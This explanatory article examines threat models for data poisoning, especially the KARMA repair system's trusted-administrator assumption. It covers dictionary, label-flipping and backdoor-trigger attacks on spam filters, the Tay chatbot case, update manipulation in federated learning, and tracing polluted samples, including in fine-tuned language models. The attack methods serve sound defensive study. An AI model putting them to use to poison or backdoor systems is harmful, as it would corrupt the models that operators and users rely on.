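# Administrator, users and attacker: a threat model for data poisoning and its assumption of a trustworthy administrator

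## Data poisoning and what a threat model specifies

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning system through its training data. The attacker adds examples to the data, or alters existing ones, so that the trained system makes the mistakes the attacker wants. Security researchers first studied the problem in spam filters and network intrusion detectors. It now extends to large language models. *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, an entry in the software-security foundation OWASP's list of ten main risks for such models, covers tampering with both the text used for initial training and the smaller data sets used to adapt a model to particular tasks.

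A threat model for data poisoning states who the attacker is and whom the defender can rely on. How dangerous poisoning is, and what anyone can do about it, depends on these assumptions. In 2018, Yinzhi Cao and colleagues proposed an unusual threat model in the paper on their repair system KARMA. It assumes an "absolutely trustworthy" administrator, users who are mostly trustworthy, and an attacker who may pollute any number of training samples. Some researchers would limit the attacker's share of the data, and some would not assume that the administrator is honest.

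### How a spam filter learns

A spam filter is a classifier, a program that assigns each input to a class. It sorts e-mails into spam and legitimate mail, known as "ham". To build one, the filter's operator collects a large number of messages, labels each "spam" or "ham", and runs an algorithm that learns a sorting rule from them. A message together with its label is a training sample. If x is a message and y is its label, the algorithm searches for the rule f that minimizes the total of ℓ(f(x), y) over all training samples, where ℓ is a penalty for a wrong answer. The total does not distinguish samples supplied honestly from samples supplied to mislead the filter.

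*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) describes how a real spam filter, SpamBayes, works. SpamBayes counts how often each word has occurred in spam and in ham (legitimate mail) and turns the counts into a spam score for the word. For a new message, it combines the scores of all the words, compares the result with two thresholds, and returns spam, ham or "unsure". Operators retrain such filters periodically on recent mail because spam changes, so any outsider who can send the victim an e-mail can contribute to the next round of training.

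### Attacks on training and attacks on the finished filter

Most spammers try to get an advertisement past a working filter by disguising its give-away words or padding it with harmless ones. Poisoning instead corrupts the filter during training, and the filter stays wrong until someone retrains or repairs it. A polluted sample is a training sample that the attacker has injected, altered or mislabelled.

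In a mislabelling attack, the attacker changes the labels of samples but not their content. For example, if the operator trains a spam filter on users' clicks of a "not spam" button, a spammer with a few accounts can click it on their own advertisements. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, calls this label flipping. It notes that flipping labels at random can do much less damage than flipping well-chosen ones, but finding the most damaging set is computationally intractable, so researchers have used approximations.

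In an injection attack, the attacker writes the samples. Huang and colleagues built one against the SpamBayes filter, called the dictionary attack, in which the attacker emails the victim messages containing a huge vocabulary, up to every word in the victim's language. Once the filter has trained on these messages as spam, it treats every word in them as more suspicious than before and starts sending legitimate email to the spam folder. The messages really are spam, so an administrator who rechecked every label would find no errors.

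A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose. For a spam filter, the trigger could be an odd string of characters. The attacker gets messages containing that string into the training data labelled as "ham" (legitimate mail), the filter learns to associate the string with legitimate mail, and later spam containing it gets through. The attacker has to act twice, once to plant the samples and once to use the trigger. The filter handles mail without the string as usual, so a test on ordinary messages is unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

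Attackers also differ in how much of the system they want to break. The dictionary attack lowers the filter's accuracy in general. The attacker may hope to annoy the victim into switching the filter off, which would let all the spammer's advertisements through. Huang and colleagues also tried a focused attack, which targets one expected message. A business owner might use it to keep customers' orders from reaching a competitor, by guessing some of the words an order will contain and sending the competitor spam full of them. In their experiment, the attacker had a 50% chance of guessing each word of the target message, and they averaged the results over 200 such attacks on an inbox of 5,000 e-mails. Both attacks were highly effective when the attacker controlled a small percentage of the training set.

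That percentage is the poisoning rate, the number of polluted samples divided by the total number of training samples. Huang and colleagues ran the dictionary attack on an initial training set of 10,000 messages. If an attacker adds 100 messages to a set of that size, the poisoning rate is 100/10,100, or just under 1%. The same 100 messages in a set of a million would give a rate of about 0.01%. Some attacks need only a small number of samples, so a low rate does not prove that a system is safe.

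### What a threat model states

For a learning system, a threat model has to settle what the attacker wants, what they know, what they can do, and whom the defender trusts. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, made an early and lasting attempt to organise the possibilities. Their own example was an intrusion detector, but the scheme carries over to spam without trouble. They sorted attacks along three axes:

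- **Influence.** A causative attack alters training through the training data, and so covers all poisoning. An exploratory attack leaves training alone and probes the finished system for weaknesses.
- **Specificity.** A targeted attack concerns one input or a handful; an indiscriminate one concerns a broad class of inputs. Barreno and colleagues treated this as a continuous scale.
- **Security violation.** An integrity attack gets something harmful classified as harmless. An availability attack causes so many errors of both kinds that the system becomes unusable.

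For poisoning, and in terms of spam, the scheme gives four combinations:

| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| **Targeted** | One particular spam message gets through | The filter becomes useless for one person or service |
| **Indiscriminate** | Some spam message gets through, no matter which | The filter becomes useless for everyone |

The axes describe the attacker's goal well but the attacker's power only roughly. Barreno and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the learning algorithm, as is standard practice in security. Cinà and colleagues divided the attacker's knowledge more finely, into knowledge of the training data, of the model and of the inputs the system will later receive. An attacker who knows everything is rarely realistic but is a useful worst case. An attacker who knows less can train a substitute model on similar data, design the poison against that model,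 and hope it also works on the real one.

Capability includes the poisoning rate, whether the attacker controls labels, content or both, and how long the attacker can continue. Huang and colleagues showed why duration matters when they poisoned a detector of network attacks by adding junk traffic and raising the amount every week. When the increase was 5% or 15% a week, the detector missed many more attacks within a few weeks. With smaller increases, the same damage took many weeks, but the poisoning was harder to notice.

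Researchers leave trust implicit more often than any other part of a threat model. Cinà and colleagues distinguish between an organisation that trains a model itself on data from doubtful outside sources and one that hands the whole job to a contractor. The contractor may be the attacker. The customer receives a model that passes an accuracy test but may contain a backdoor, and never learns what data was used to train it. Naming three parties helps to distinguish such cases. The administrator collects the data and trains, maintains and repairs the system. Users work with the trained system and may report its errors. A contributor is anyone whose data, labels or feedback enter training, so a person who presses the "not spam" button is both a user and a contributor.

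Defenders also make assumptions. A given defence may need access to the training data, a separate set of clean samples for checking, control over the training procedure, or access to the model's internal parameters. Cinà and colleagues present these as technical requirements in their survey, but they also involve trust. For example, defenders know that a set of samples is clean only if someone reliable has verified it.

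### Why a defence needs a threat model

No one can say whether a defence works without specifying the attack. Rechecking labels would stop the spammer who uses the "not spam" button but not the dictionary attack. Barreno and colleagues illustrated mathematically how much depends on a single assumption. Their simple anomaly detector draws a sphere of fixed radius around the average of its training data, treats whatever falls inside as normal, and retrains on the points it has accepted. An attacker who wants it to accept a point outside the sphere keeps adding new points at the edge, on the side facing the target. Each retraining then moves the average, and with it the sphere, towards the target.

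The number of points an attacker needs to move the sphere depends on whether the detector started with honest data. If all the training data comes from the attacker, a single point can move the sphere by one full radius. If the detector starts with N honest points, the attacker needs at least N(e^D − 1) points to move it by D radii. With 1,000 honest points and a distance of one radius, that is more than 1,700. The algorithm and the attack are the same in both cases, but the detector looks hopeless in the first and fairly sturdy in the second.

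A defender might hope to avoid all this by testing the system against known attacks. Barreno and colleagues warned that measuring a learner against one type of attack leads to an arms race, as adversaries come up with attacks that the evaluation did not represent. Huang and colleagues accordingly described security as a game with an order of moves. The defender chooses a learning algorithm; the attacker, who may know that choice, decides how to corrupt the data; only then do training and evaluation take place. Cinà and colleagues write many poisoning attacks as a nested optimisation problem with the same structure:

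maximise over δ: L(V, θ\*), where θ\* minimises the training loss on D ∪ D_p(δ)

Here D is the clean training data, and D_p(δ) is the set of polluted samples after the attacker has changed them by δ. Training produces the parameters θ\*, and L(V, θ\*) is their error on a set V of clean test samples. The attacker chooses the δ that maximizes this error after the administrator has trained the model honestly.

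Theorists were stating limits on the attacker mathematically well before 2006. The earliest theoretical work that Barreno and colleagues knew of was by Kearns and Li, who studied how much malicious error a learner can tolerate. They found that for a learner to keep its error rate within ε, the attacker's share of the training samples must in general be below ε/(1 + ε). For a filter allowed 10% errors, that share must be below about 9%. Such a guarantee holds only if the threat model bounds the poisoning rate.

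### The case of Tay

Writers on data poisoning often cite Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter and two messaging services on 23 March 2016. Microsoft had designed it to talk like a young American and to improve through conversation. Kantrowitz's *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* quotes an interview from before the launch in which the Microsoft researcher Kati London said, "The more you talk to her the smarter she gets". Trolls targeted Tay, and it was soon praising Hitler. According to Ethics Unwrapped's *A.I. & Trust* (2025), a University of Texas case study, Microsoft first deleted the worst tweets and took the bot offline in less than 16 hours.

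In the usual account, hostile users taught Tay to talk like them. Cinà and colleagues cite it as an example of poisoning "carried out in practice", and OWASP's references include an entry named "Tay Poisoning" in ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the research organisation MITRE. Microsoft's first public statement, reported by Ingram (2016) the next day, also linked Tay's responses to learning: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". In its fuller apology, *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016), Microsoft instead blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who "exploited a vulnerability". Microsoft did not disclose what the vulnerability was.

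Two bloggers attributed Tay's objectionable tweets to a function that made it repeat any text a user dictated after the words "repeat after me". Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science, reconstructed the day on his blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016). Users of the message board 4chan had been baiting Tay since late morning without much success. At about 16:50 a Twitter user stumbled on the command, and five minutes later instructions were up on 4chan. Thomas at first believed that the dictated phrases had also entered Tay's language system and resurfaced in later conversations, which would have been data poisoning. He withdrew the claim when he could find no evidence of it. Davi Ottenheimer went further in *Repeat After Me* (2016), on the blog flyingpenguin, and argued that learning had nothing to do with the abuse. He wrote that he had gone through tens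 of thousands of tweets and that the objectionable ones were almost always dictated.

"Almost always" allows for exceptions. Asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism", which nobody had told it to say. But a reply that nobody dictated was not necessarily something users had taught the bot that day. Thomas attributed this one to the ordinary clumsiness of a program that assembles sentences from a large body of text, and a press report in the AI Incident Database notes that Microsoft had built Tay on public data before any troll spoke to it.

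The public evidence suggests, but does not prove, that users dictated most of Tay's worst tweets. It does not establish that anyone corrupted Tay through training. Thomas admitted having no access to the code, and only Microsoft's records could show whether users' messages changed what the bot had learned. The cause matters because removing the trolls' messages from the training data would have helped only if Tay had trained on them. To stop the bot from copying text on command, Microsoft would have had to remove the command.

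## The administrator, the users and the attacker, and the case for trusting the administrator

*Efficient Repair of Polluted Machine Learning Systems via Causal Unlearning* (Cao, Yu and colleagues, 2018) sets out its threat model in one paragraph and two scenarios. The administrator, who trains and maintains the system, is "absolutely trustworthy". A minority of users may be malicious, and the attacker pollutes the training data to subvert the system. The paper separately describes how an administrator would deploy KARMA in three stages, which are training, use and repair.

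| | Administrator | Users | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Aim** | A system that classifies correctly | Mostly the same, though some want to mislead the administrator | Misclassifications, at little risk of getting caught |
| **Training** | Collects data, may screen it, trains the system | No stated part | Gets polluted samples into the data |
| **Use** | Receives error reports | Use the system and report its errors, truly or falsely | No stated part |
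| **Repair** | Verifies reports, runs KARMA, decides what to delete | Report any errors that remain | May take over new contributors |

In the spam filter example, the administrator trains the filter on e-mail that may include polluted samples. She may have screened the data first, but some polluted samples got through. Users then complain about misclassified messages. The administrator, or an "other trusted person", checks the complaints and puts the genuine ones into the oracle set with their correct labels. KARMA uses the oracle set to search the training data for the samples that caused the errors. The administrator inspects what KARMA finds before having it delete the samples she judges to be polluted.

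A malicious user can report a correctly classified message as an error. The administrator rejects the report when she checks it and may block that user from reporting again.

The attacker can in theory pollute an "arbitrary number" of training samples. Cao and colleagues add that in practice an attacker wants to pollute only as many as needed, because a smaller number is harder to notice. This is a guess about the attacker's motives, and the threat model does not depend on it.

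### Crowd workers and honeypots

How an attacker reaches the training data depends on how the administrator collects it. Cao and colleagues describe a mislabelling scenario and an injection scenario.

In the mislabelling scenario, the administrator already has the samples and pays crowd workers to label them, for example through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Some workers deliberately give wrong labels, but they cannot change the samples themselves because the administrator supplied them. To test KARMA against this attack, Cao and colleagues simulated 1,000 workers who each labelled about 466 e-mails from a public collection. Between 5% and 30% of the workers were malicious. Some of these mislabelled everything they received, while others mislabelled only spam, only legitimate e-mail, or only messages containing a particular word such as "laptop" or "schedule".

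In the injection scenario, the administrator collects examples of spam or malware with a honeypot, a decoy set up to attract malicious material. An attacker works out what the honeypot is for and sends it specially written messages. The attacker has complete control over their content but cannot choose their label, because everything that arrives at the honeypot enters the training set as malicious. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes works this way, and Cao and colleagues used versions of it in which the polluted messages made up about 0.5% to 4% of the training set.

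Neither scenario limits the attacker's share of the data. An attacker who controls every crowd worker can make every label wrong, for a poisoning rate of 100%. The number of polluted samples is then capped only by the number the administrator sends out for labelling. With a honeypot there is no such cap, and the attacker can bring the rate as close to 100% as they like. For example, adding 90,000 polluted messages to 10,000 honest ones would give a rate of 90%. Cao and colleagues tested rates only up to 30%, so the threat model allows much stronger attacks than those they tested KARMA against.

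Each scenario limits the kind of change an attacker can make. To plant a backdoor that lets spam through, an attacker needs the training data to include messages that contain the trigger and are labeled ham, but a honeypot labels everything as spam. A crowd worker can get closer by labeling every spam message that contains a certain word as ham. But the worker must choose a word that already appears in the administrator's samples, and other people's legitimate mail may well contain it too.

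Some attackers can both write samples and label them. For example, a spammer who presses "not spam" on their own advertisements does both, and so fits neither scenario. Cao and colleagues say they do not restrict the attacker's capability, so their general threat model seems to include this spammer, but they did not test KARMA against such an attack.

### Who counts as a user, and who as the attacker

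Cao and colleagues do not say whether crowd workers count as users, and the answer affects how strong the attacker is. If the workers are users, most of them are trustworthy. When every worker labels the same number of samples, as in the experiments, a malicious minority can corrupt fewer than half of the labels. The threat model would then limit the poisoning rate, and "arbitrary number" would be wrong for the mislabelling scenario.

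It makes more sense to treat crowd workers as a separate group from users. In the deployment example, users appear only after training, when they receive e-mail and complain about errors. Crowd workers are contributors, and the threat model includes no assumption about how many contributors are honest.

It is also unclear whether a malicious user is the attacker or somebody else. The paper opens with the example of Tay, a chatbot that it says Twitter users taught to be racist, though the public evidence does not support this account. The users are the attackers in that example, but the threat model lists users and the attacker as different parties. The same ambiguity applies to crowd workers. Cao and colleagues refer in one place to workers with malicious intent, and in another to attackers who "may compromise new turks", as if an outsider were taking the workers over.

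If malicious users and the attacker are different people, the users are mainly a nuisance, and the administrator can deal with them by checking their reports. If they are the same person, that person can coordinate poisoning with false reports. For example, they might poison the filter so that it blocks one company's mail, then file hundreds of false complaints from other accounts so that the administrator takes longer to get to the company's genuine complaint. A careful defender should plan for this case, since a spammer can open an ordinary e-mail account.

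### The argument for a trusted administrator

Cao and colleagues assert that the administrator is trustworthy and list her duties in the same sentence, but the paper gives no argument that she is trustworthy. Although having a duty doesn't make anyone likely to perform it, her duties suggest a fairly strong argument for leaving a malicious administrator out of the threat model.

Poisoning is useful to people who cannot change the system directly. A spammer corrupts the training data because they cannot log in and change the filter. The administrator can pick the data, rewrite the labels, alter the training program, or replace the finished filter with one that lets through every message from a friend. If she wanted to sabotage the system, she could do it directly instead of poisoning the training data.

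No defence that the administrator runs herself could stop her if she were malicious. With KARMA, she could dismiss genuine complaints as false, enter wrong labels in the oracle set, refuse to delete polluted samples, or delete honest ones. A more accurate search algorithm would make no difference, because she could ignore its results. If researchers had to assume a malicious administrator, every repair tool of this kind would fail, so they could not tell a good one from a bad one.

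The same reasoning is common elsewhere in computer security. The sixth of Microsoft's *10 Immutable Laws of Security* is "A computer is only as secure as the administrator is trustworthy". Somebody has to install software, manage accounts and set security policies, and whoever can do these things can also undo any protection on the machine and hide the evidence. Microsoft concludes that with an untrustworthy administrator, "you have absolutely no security". The law is unchanged in the second version of the list, on Microsoft's *The immutable laws of security* page.

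Another argument for trusting the administrator is self-interest. *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (Blanco-Justicia, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2020) assumes an honest operator on the grounds that a rational one has no interest in damaging their own model. This is plausible for a company that depends on its spam filter, but less convincing for the employee who looks after the filter, whose interests may differ from the company's. Ross Anderson writes in *What Is Security Engineering?*, the opening chapter of his textbook *Security Engineering*, that the main threat to a bank's bookkeeping system is the bank's own staff, and that banks fire about 1% of them each year, mostly for petty dishonesty.

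Anderson also distinguishes between "trusted" and "trustworthy", which people often confuse. A trusted component is one whose failure can break the security policy, while a trustworthy component is one that won't fail. In his example, a US National Security Agency employee caught selling secret keys to a foreign diplomat is trusted but not trustworthy. The argument from the administrator's powers shows that she is trusted, because if she fails, so does everything else. Cao and colleagues make the stronger assumption that she is trustworthy.

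The assumption of a trustworthy administrator is therefore best read as defining KARMA's purpose, which is to help an honest administrator repair damage done by other people. Whether a particular administrator is honest is a separate question, and Microsoft did not take the answer for granted. It advised employers to check administrators' references, to require two people for software installations, and to keep each system's audit records on another system with a different administrator. The argument above does not rule out these checks, because other people carry them out and it applies only to defences that the administrator runs herself.

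### Three meanings of "trustworthy"

An "absolutely trustworthy" administrator has to be honest, to be right, and to be the only person using her powers. These can fail separately.

Honest intent means that the administrator wants the system to work and does not secretly help an attacker. Almost all of the previous argument is about honest intent.

An honest administrator can still make mistakes. Cao and colleagues assume that every sample in the oracle set has its correct label. A careful person can usually label ordinary spam correctly. Malware is harder to recognise by eye, so they allow a program to check it by running the suspicious code and observing its behaviour. The administrator also has to decide which training samples found by KARMA are really polluted. In a dictionary attack the labels are correct, so she would have to notice the messages' bizarre vocabulary.

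The experiments do not show how often a real administrator would get this wrong. Cao and colleagues assembled the oracle sets automatically from e-mails in the same public collection, and they measured the repaired filter's accuracy without anyone reviewing the deletions. The argument that no defence can work does not apply to mistakes, because an administrator who wants to get the answer right, unlike a malicious one, will listen to a second reviewer.

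Finally, trusting the administrator requires that nobody else controls her accounts and machines. The operating system treats anyone who logs in with her password as her, which is the reason given in Microsoft's fifth law, on weak passwords. If her password is stolen, her honesty and competence don't protect the system, because the thief has all of her powers without her interest in keeping it healthy.

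This third meaning matters to the threat model because it restricts the attacker to the places where data and labels come in. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) likewise distinguishes adding samples, which is normally all an attacker can do, from changing those already in the training set, which requires breaching the defender's database. Someone who broke into the administrator's account could change both content and labels, in both classes, and could falsify the oracle set. Cao and colleagues let the attacker pollute any number of samples, but only from outside.

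### The same assumption in other research

The phrase "absolutely trustworthy" is unusually strong, but many papers on poisoning make a similar assumption. The assumption is easy to see in federated learning, which trains one model on data spread over many devices. A central server sends the current model to the devices. Each device trains it a little further on its own private data and sends back an update, the change in the model's parameters. The server averages the updates, applies the result to the model, and starts another round. The device owners are contributors, and whoever runs the server, often called the aggregator, is the administrator.

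In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020) assume that the aggregator is "honest and not compromised", which covers both its intent and who controls its machines. Their attacker may add devices, break into other people's, or bribe the owners, but each malicious participant can alter only the training data on their own device. A table of attacks in the 2020 survey *Threats to Federated Learning* attributes poisoning to participants and lists the server only as a possible source of attacks on the privacy of participants' data.

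Many researchers accept that the server may spy on participants. In *VFEFL* (2025), the server is "honest-but-curious", meaning that it carries out the training procedure faithfully but may try to work out participants' private data. This trust is narrower than the trust Cao and colleagues require. The server also doesn't have to judge individual samples, since it never sees them. *Defending against Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning via User Elimination* (Galanis, 2024) gives the server a role closer to that of KARMA's administrator. The paper assumes that some users are malicious and relies on the server to detect and remove them.

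An honest server does not by itself prevent poisoning. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues show that if the server simply averages the updates, one malicious participant can produce any average they want. To get an average of T from m participants, the attacker sends mT minus the sum of everyone else's updates. Suppose there are ten participants, each update is a single number, and the nine honest participants all send 1. An attacker who wants an average of 5 sends 41, because (9 + 41)/10 = 5. The attacker needs to know or estimate what the others are sending, which becomes easier late in training, when updates change little from round to round.

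Work on ordinary, centralised training usually gives the defender full control of the process. In *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024) study a defender who trains an image classifier with their own well-tested code on a large data set from an outside source. The attacker can change part of the data but has no control over training. The defender also has 250 examples that are guaranteed to be clean. Alex and colleagues reason that trusted people could produce or check that many by hand. The guarantee assumes that these people judge correctly, as Cao and colleagues assume for the oracle set. Attack papers limit the attacker in the same way. In *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026), the adversary can manipulate the training data but has no access to the victim's training procedure or the finished model's internals.

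The closest match to the 2018 threat model is in *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024), which also deals with repairing a model after it has been damaged. The adversary can manipulate any portion of the input data, including the labels, and the model's developer repairs it. As in the 2018 threat model, the attacker has great power over the data and the defender is fully trusted.

Many researchers assume a trustworthy administrator because the assumption is convenient for studying polluted data by itself. Its popularity is not evidence that administrators are usually honest. Some researchers do without it. Cinà and colleagues allow for a malicious contractor. *PRoVeFL* (2026), a design for federated learning, splits the administrator's job between two or more servers and needs only one of them to be honest.

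## How a trusted administrator finds and removes polluted samples

KARMA works backwards from errors. If polluted samples have made a spam filter block legitimate mail, taking them out of the training data should let the mail through again. Working on a copy of the filter, KARMA looks for the part of the training set whose removal corrects the errors in the oracle set. It measures progress by the filter's accuracy on that set:

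accuracy = 1 − (misclassified oracle samples) / (all oracle samples)

A training set of only 100 messages has more than 10^30 possible subsets, too many to test them all. Cao and colleagues therefore designed KARMA to test groups of similar samples, assuming that similar samples with the same label usually have similar effects on the filter.

### From complaints to suspects

KARMA measures how unlike two samples are with a divergence score:

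d(x, y) = 1 / (number of features that x and y share)

In e-mail, the features are words. Suppose a dictionary attack has made the filter block customers' orders, and one blocked order contains 60 different words. A dictionary message contains nearly all of them, so its score against the order is about 1/60. An ordinary spam message that shares ten words with the order scores 1/10. The lower score points to the dictionary message. Words that occur in only one of the two messages being compared don't affect the score. When Cao and colleagues tried ordinary geometric distance, which counts those words, KARMA often failed to restore the filter's accuracy.

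KARMA begins its search with the misclassified messages in the oracle set. It separates them by correct label, divides each group into clusters of similar messages, and finds the training sample closest to the centre of each cluster. These training samples, called seeds, are the first suspects.

KARMA then grows a group around each seed by adding one training sample at a time, always the one that shares the most features with what the group already has in common. A group that starts from a dictionary message tends to take in the other dictionary messages first and reaches unpolluted mail only when those run out.

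To decide how large the group should be, KARMA removes progressively larger versions of it from the filter and measures the accuracy each time. Suppose the filter misclassifies 150 of 200 oracle messages, an accuracy of 25%. Removing 50 dictionary messages might raise this to 60%, and removing all 100 might raise it to 90%. Any further removals would take out genuine spam, and the accuracy would start to fall. KARMA takes the first peak as the group's proper size. If the accuracy falls from the start, it treats the group as unpolluted. To save time, it first tries widely spaced sizes, perhaps every hundredth, then searches around the peak in smaller steps.

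When the seeds run out, KARMA picks new ones at random from the remaining samples until every training sample has been in a group, so an attacker cannot escape the search by making polluted samples look unlike the mail users complain about. KARMA removes the suspicious groups one by one, checking that each removal still helps, and repeats the process on the remaining samples. It stops when the accuracy satisfies the administrator or no further removal improves it.

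The administrator has to inspect the suspected samples before deleting any, because unpolluted samples can cause errors too. If the training data includes very little mail of some kind, such as hotel bookings, the filter may mark bookings as spam because they resemble correctly labeled spam. Collecting more bookings would fix this, but KARMA cannot do that.

### Subtracting a sample from a trained filter

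KARMA must repeatedly determine how the filter would behave without a certain group of samples. Retraining the filter from scratch each time would be very slow. Cao and Yang's 2015 paper *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* described a faster method, machine unlearning, which removes the influence of chosen training samples from a model without full retraining.

One removal method works for algorithms that use the training data only through a small number of sums. The administrator stores these sums with the model. To remove a sample, she subtracts its contribution from each sum and recalculates the model. SpamBayes, for example, counts how many spam messages contain each word. If 300 of 5,000 spam messages contain "laptop", the rate is 6%. If the administrator removes 100 dictionary messages that all contain the word, 200 of 4,900 remain, or about 4.1%. Training without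 those messages would have given the same rate.

Cao and Yang reported that one detector of malicious JavaScript took more than a day to retrain but less than a second to unlearn a polluted sample. Neural networks are harder to reduce to a few stored sums because they learn through a long series of small adjustments, each building on the last. Removing one early sample therefore changes every adjustment that follows.

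### Where the repair depends on the administrator

The administrator can spoil the repair at almost every step, deliberately or by accident.

| Step | If she is mistaken | If she is dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| Checking complaints | Wrong labels enter the oracle set | She rejects complaints about an accomplice's spam |
| Adding correctly classified messages to the oracle set | With too few, KARMA suspects more honest samples | She leaves out mail from senders she wants to harm |
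| Running the search | Little can go wrong, since KARMA does the work | She gives KARMA a doctored training set |
| Inspecting suspects | She clears polluted samples or condemns honest ones | She does either on purpose |
| Stopping | She settles for an accuracy that hides rare errors | She stops before KARMA reaches her accomplice's samples |

Wrong labels in the oracle set are especially damaging because KARMA treats them as the truth. Suppose a user reports 30 fraudulent messages as legitimate mail that the filter wrongly blocked, and the administrator believes the report. KARMA counts 30 errors and searches for training samples that resemble these messages. It finds correctly labelled examples of fraud, and the measured accuracy rises when it removes them. It then recommends deleting the samples that the filter needs to recognise fraud. Only the administrator's inspection can now prevent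 the damage, and the administrator has already misjudged these messages.

### How well KARMA performed

Cao and colleagues ran 45 mislabelling attacks and 50 dictionary attacks on SpamBayes, with poisoning rates from 0.5% to 30%. The training set had 465,661 e-mails, and the oracle sets had roughly 5,000 to 15,000. KARMA found at least 98.0% of the polluted samples in every attack, with a median of 99.2%. On 25,870 e-mails set aside for testing, the repaired filters came within 0.9 percentage points of a filter trained on the original data. A typical repair took about six times as long as training the filter, and the slowest took 34 times as long.

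KARMA was also tested on two other systems: a spam filter that uses a different learning algorithm, a support vector machine, and a JavaScript malware detector. KARMA found 98.9% of the 15,520 polluted scripts in the detector's training data. Both systems returned to within one percentage point of their original accuracy.

Simpler repairs that used the oracle set without finding the polluted samples did much worse. Cao and colleagues trained a new filter on the oracle set alone, and its accuracy stayed below 60%. Accuracy stayed below 70% when they instead added the oracle set's correct labels to the polluted training data.

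The mislabelling attacks left the filter with an accuracy between 15.2% and 51%, often worse than guessing, even though at least 70% of the crowd workers were honest. Cao and colleagues do not explain why accuracy fell so low, though SpamBayes's third answer, "unsure", may account for some of it. A filter this badly broken makes plenty of errors for KARMA to trace. A spammer who wants only their own advertisements to get through would cause far fewer.

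In an experiment with a randomly chosen mislabelling attack, KARMA found 98.2% of the polluted samples when given the full oracle set of misclassified e-mails. It found 98% with half of those e-mails, 96.9% with a third, and 83.2% with a tenth. Repeating the repair three times, with a fresh tenth of the errors each time, brought the figure back to 98.2%. Repeated repairs can therefore make up for a shortage of reported errors, as long as users keep reporting the errors that remain after each repair.

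The test attacks came from earlier research or from simple simulations, and none was built to evade KARMA. Cao and colleagues argue that KARMA would resist attackers because it searches the whole training set and an administrator checks the results. That is reasonable, but they did not test it against an attacker who knew how KARMA forms its groups.

### How many e-mails she has to inspect

KARMA is meant to spare the administrator from reading the whole training set. For an attack that pollutes 1% of it, Cao and colleagues estimated that she would have to check an oracle set of 2% plus the polluted 1%, or 3% in total. With 10,000 training e-mails, that means 200 oracle samples and 100 suspects. If the attack polluted 30% instead, the number of suspects would rise to 3,000, with the oracle set still at 200.

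These estimates assume that KARMA suspects only polluted samples, but Cao and colleagues' own results show otherwise. In the median case, KARMA left 90.8% of the honest samples alone, so it wrongly suspected about 9.2% of them. Applying both medians to 10,000 e-mails gives a much longer list:

| | 1% polluted | 30% polluted |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle samples to check | 200 | 200 |
| Polluted suspects | 99 | 2,976 |
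| Honest suspects | 911 | 644 |
| **Total to check** | **1,210** | **3,820** |

At 1% pollution, the administrator's work falls about eightfold, much less than the thirtyfold reduction that Cao and colleagues claim. She has to pick out 99 polluted messages from more than 1,000 suspects.

Cao and colleagues tried a second divergence score that accounts for how often each word occurs in a group. KARMA then wrongly flagged only 7.7% of the honest samples, but it also missed 7.7% of the polluted ones. It did worse with an oracle set that contained no correctly classified e-mails, wrongly flagging between 14% and 21% of the honest samples.

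Deleting every suspect without inspection would save the administrator time and probably not reduce average accuracy. The repaired filters did well in the experiments without any review, and Cao and colleagues suggest that many of the honest suspects were noisy examples that contributed little. But deletion could still make the filter worse on a rare kind of mail. If the suspects include most of the training set's messages in Welsh, for example, deleting them could leave Welsh speakers with a worse filter while hardly changing the average.

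### Tracing errors in neural networks

The spam filters in these experiments are simple by current standards. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool for neural networks that starts from a single misclassified input. The tool groups the training samples by their effect on the model's parameters, then uses a form of unlearning to identify groups that did not contribute to the error. It sets those groups aside, divides up the rest again, and repeats this until only the samples responsible for the error remain.

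Shan and colleagues tested the tool on six types of attack against image classifiers and malware detectors. It achieved over 98.4% precision (the share of suspects that are polluted) and 96.8% recall (the share of polluted samples that the tool finds). In a set of 10,000 samples with 100 polluted ones, that would mean about 98 suspects, of which one or two would be unpolluted. KARMA's median figures imply more than 900 unpolluted suspects in a set of the same size, although the two groups tested different systems. Shan and colleagues wanted high precision because a trace may lead to a person, and they did not want to accuse innocent people.

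Like Cao and colleagues, Shan and colleagues assume a trustworthy administrator, with the model's owner or a trusted third party running the tool. But their attacker is weaker and can pollute at most half of the training data. The tool traces only the cause of the error it is given, so if two attackers have each planted a backdoor and only one has been used, the other stays in place. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) extended this kind of tracing to federated learning, where the aim is to find malicious participants.

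An older approach judges training samples one at a time. An influence function estimates how much the model's error on a test input t would change if one training sample z counted for slightly more:

influence(t, z) ≈ −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(t) and ∇L(z) describe how the error on each sample changes as the model's parameters change, and H describes how the training error curves around the current parameters. This method has the advantage of not requiring anyone to remove anything from the model. But polluted samples often work as a group. If 500 of them plant a backdoor, removing any one makes almost no difference. When Shan and colleagues used influence functions to trace a backdoor in an image classifier, precision and recall were below 69%. On a larger collection of images, the calculation was still running after 15 days on four graphics processors.

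### Tracing errors in language models

Influence functions do even worse on language models. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral (trained them further on a smaller data set) using a mixture of harmless and harmful examples. They then tried to trace a harmful answer from each model to the harmful examples. When half of the examples were harmful, influence functions usually picked out a harmful one as the most influential. When 8% were harmful, they did so at most 21% of the time.

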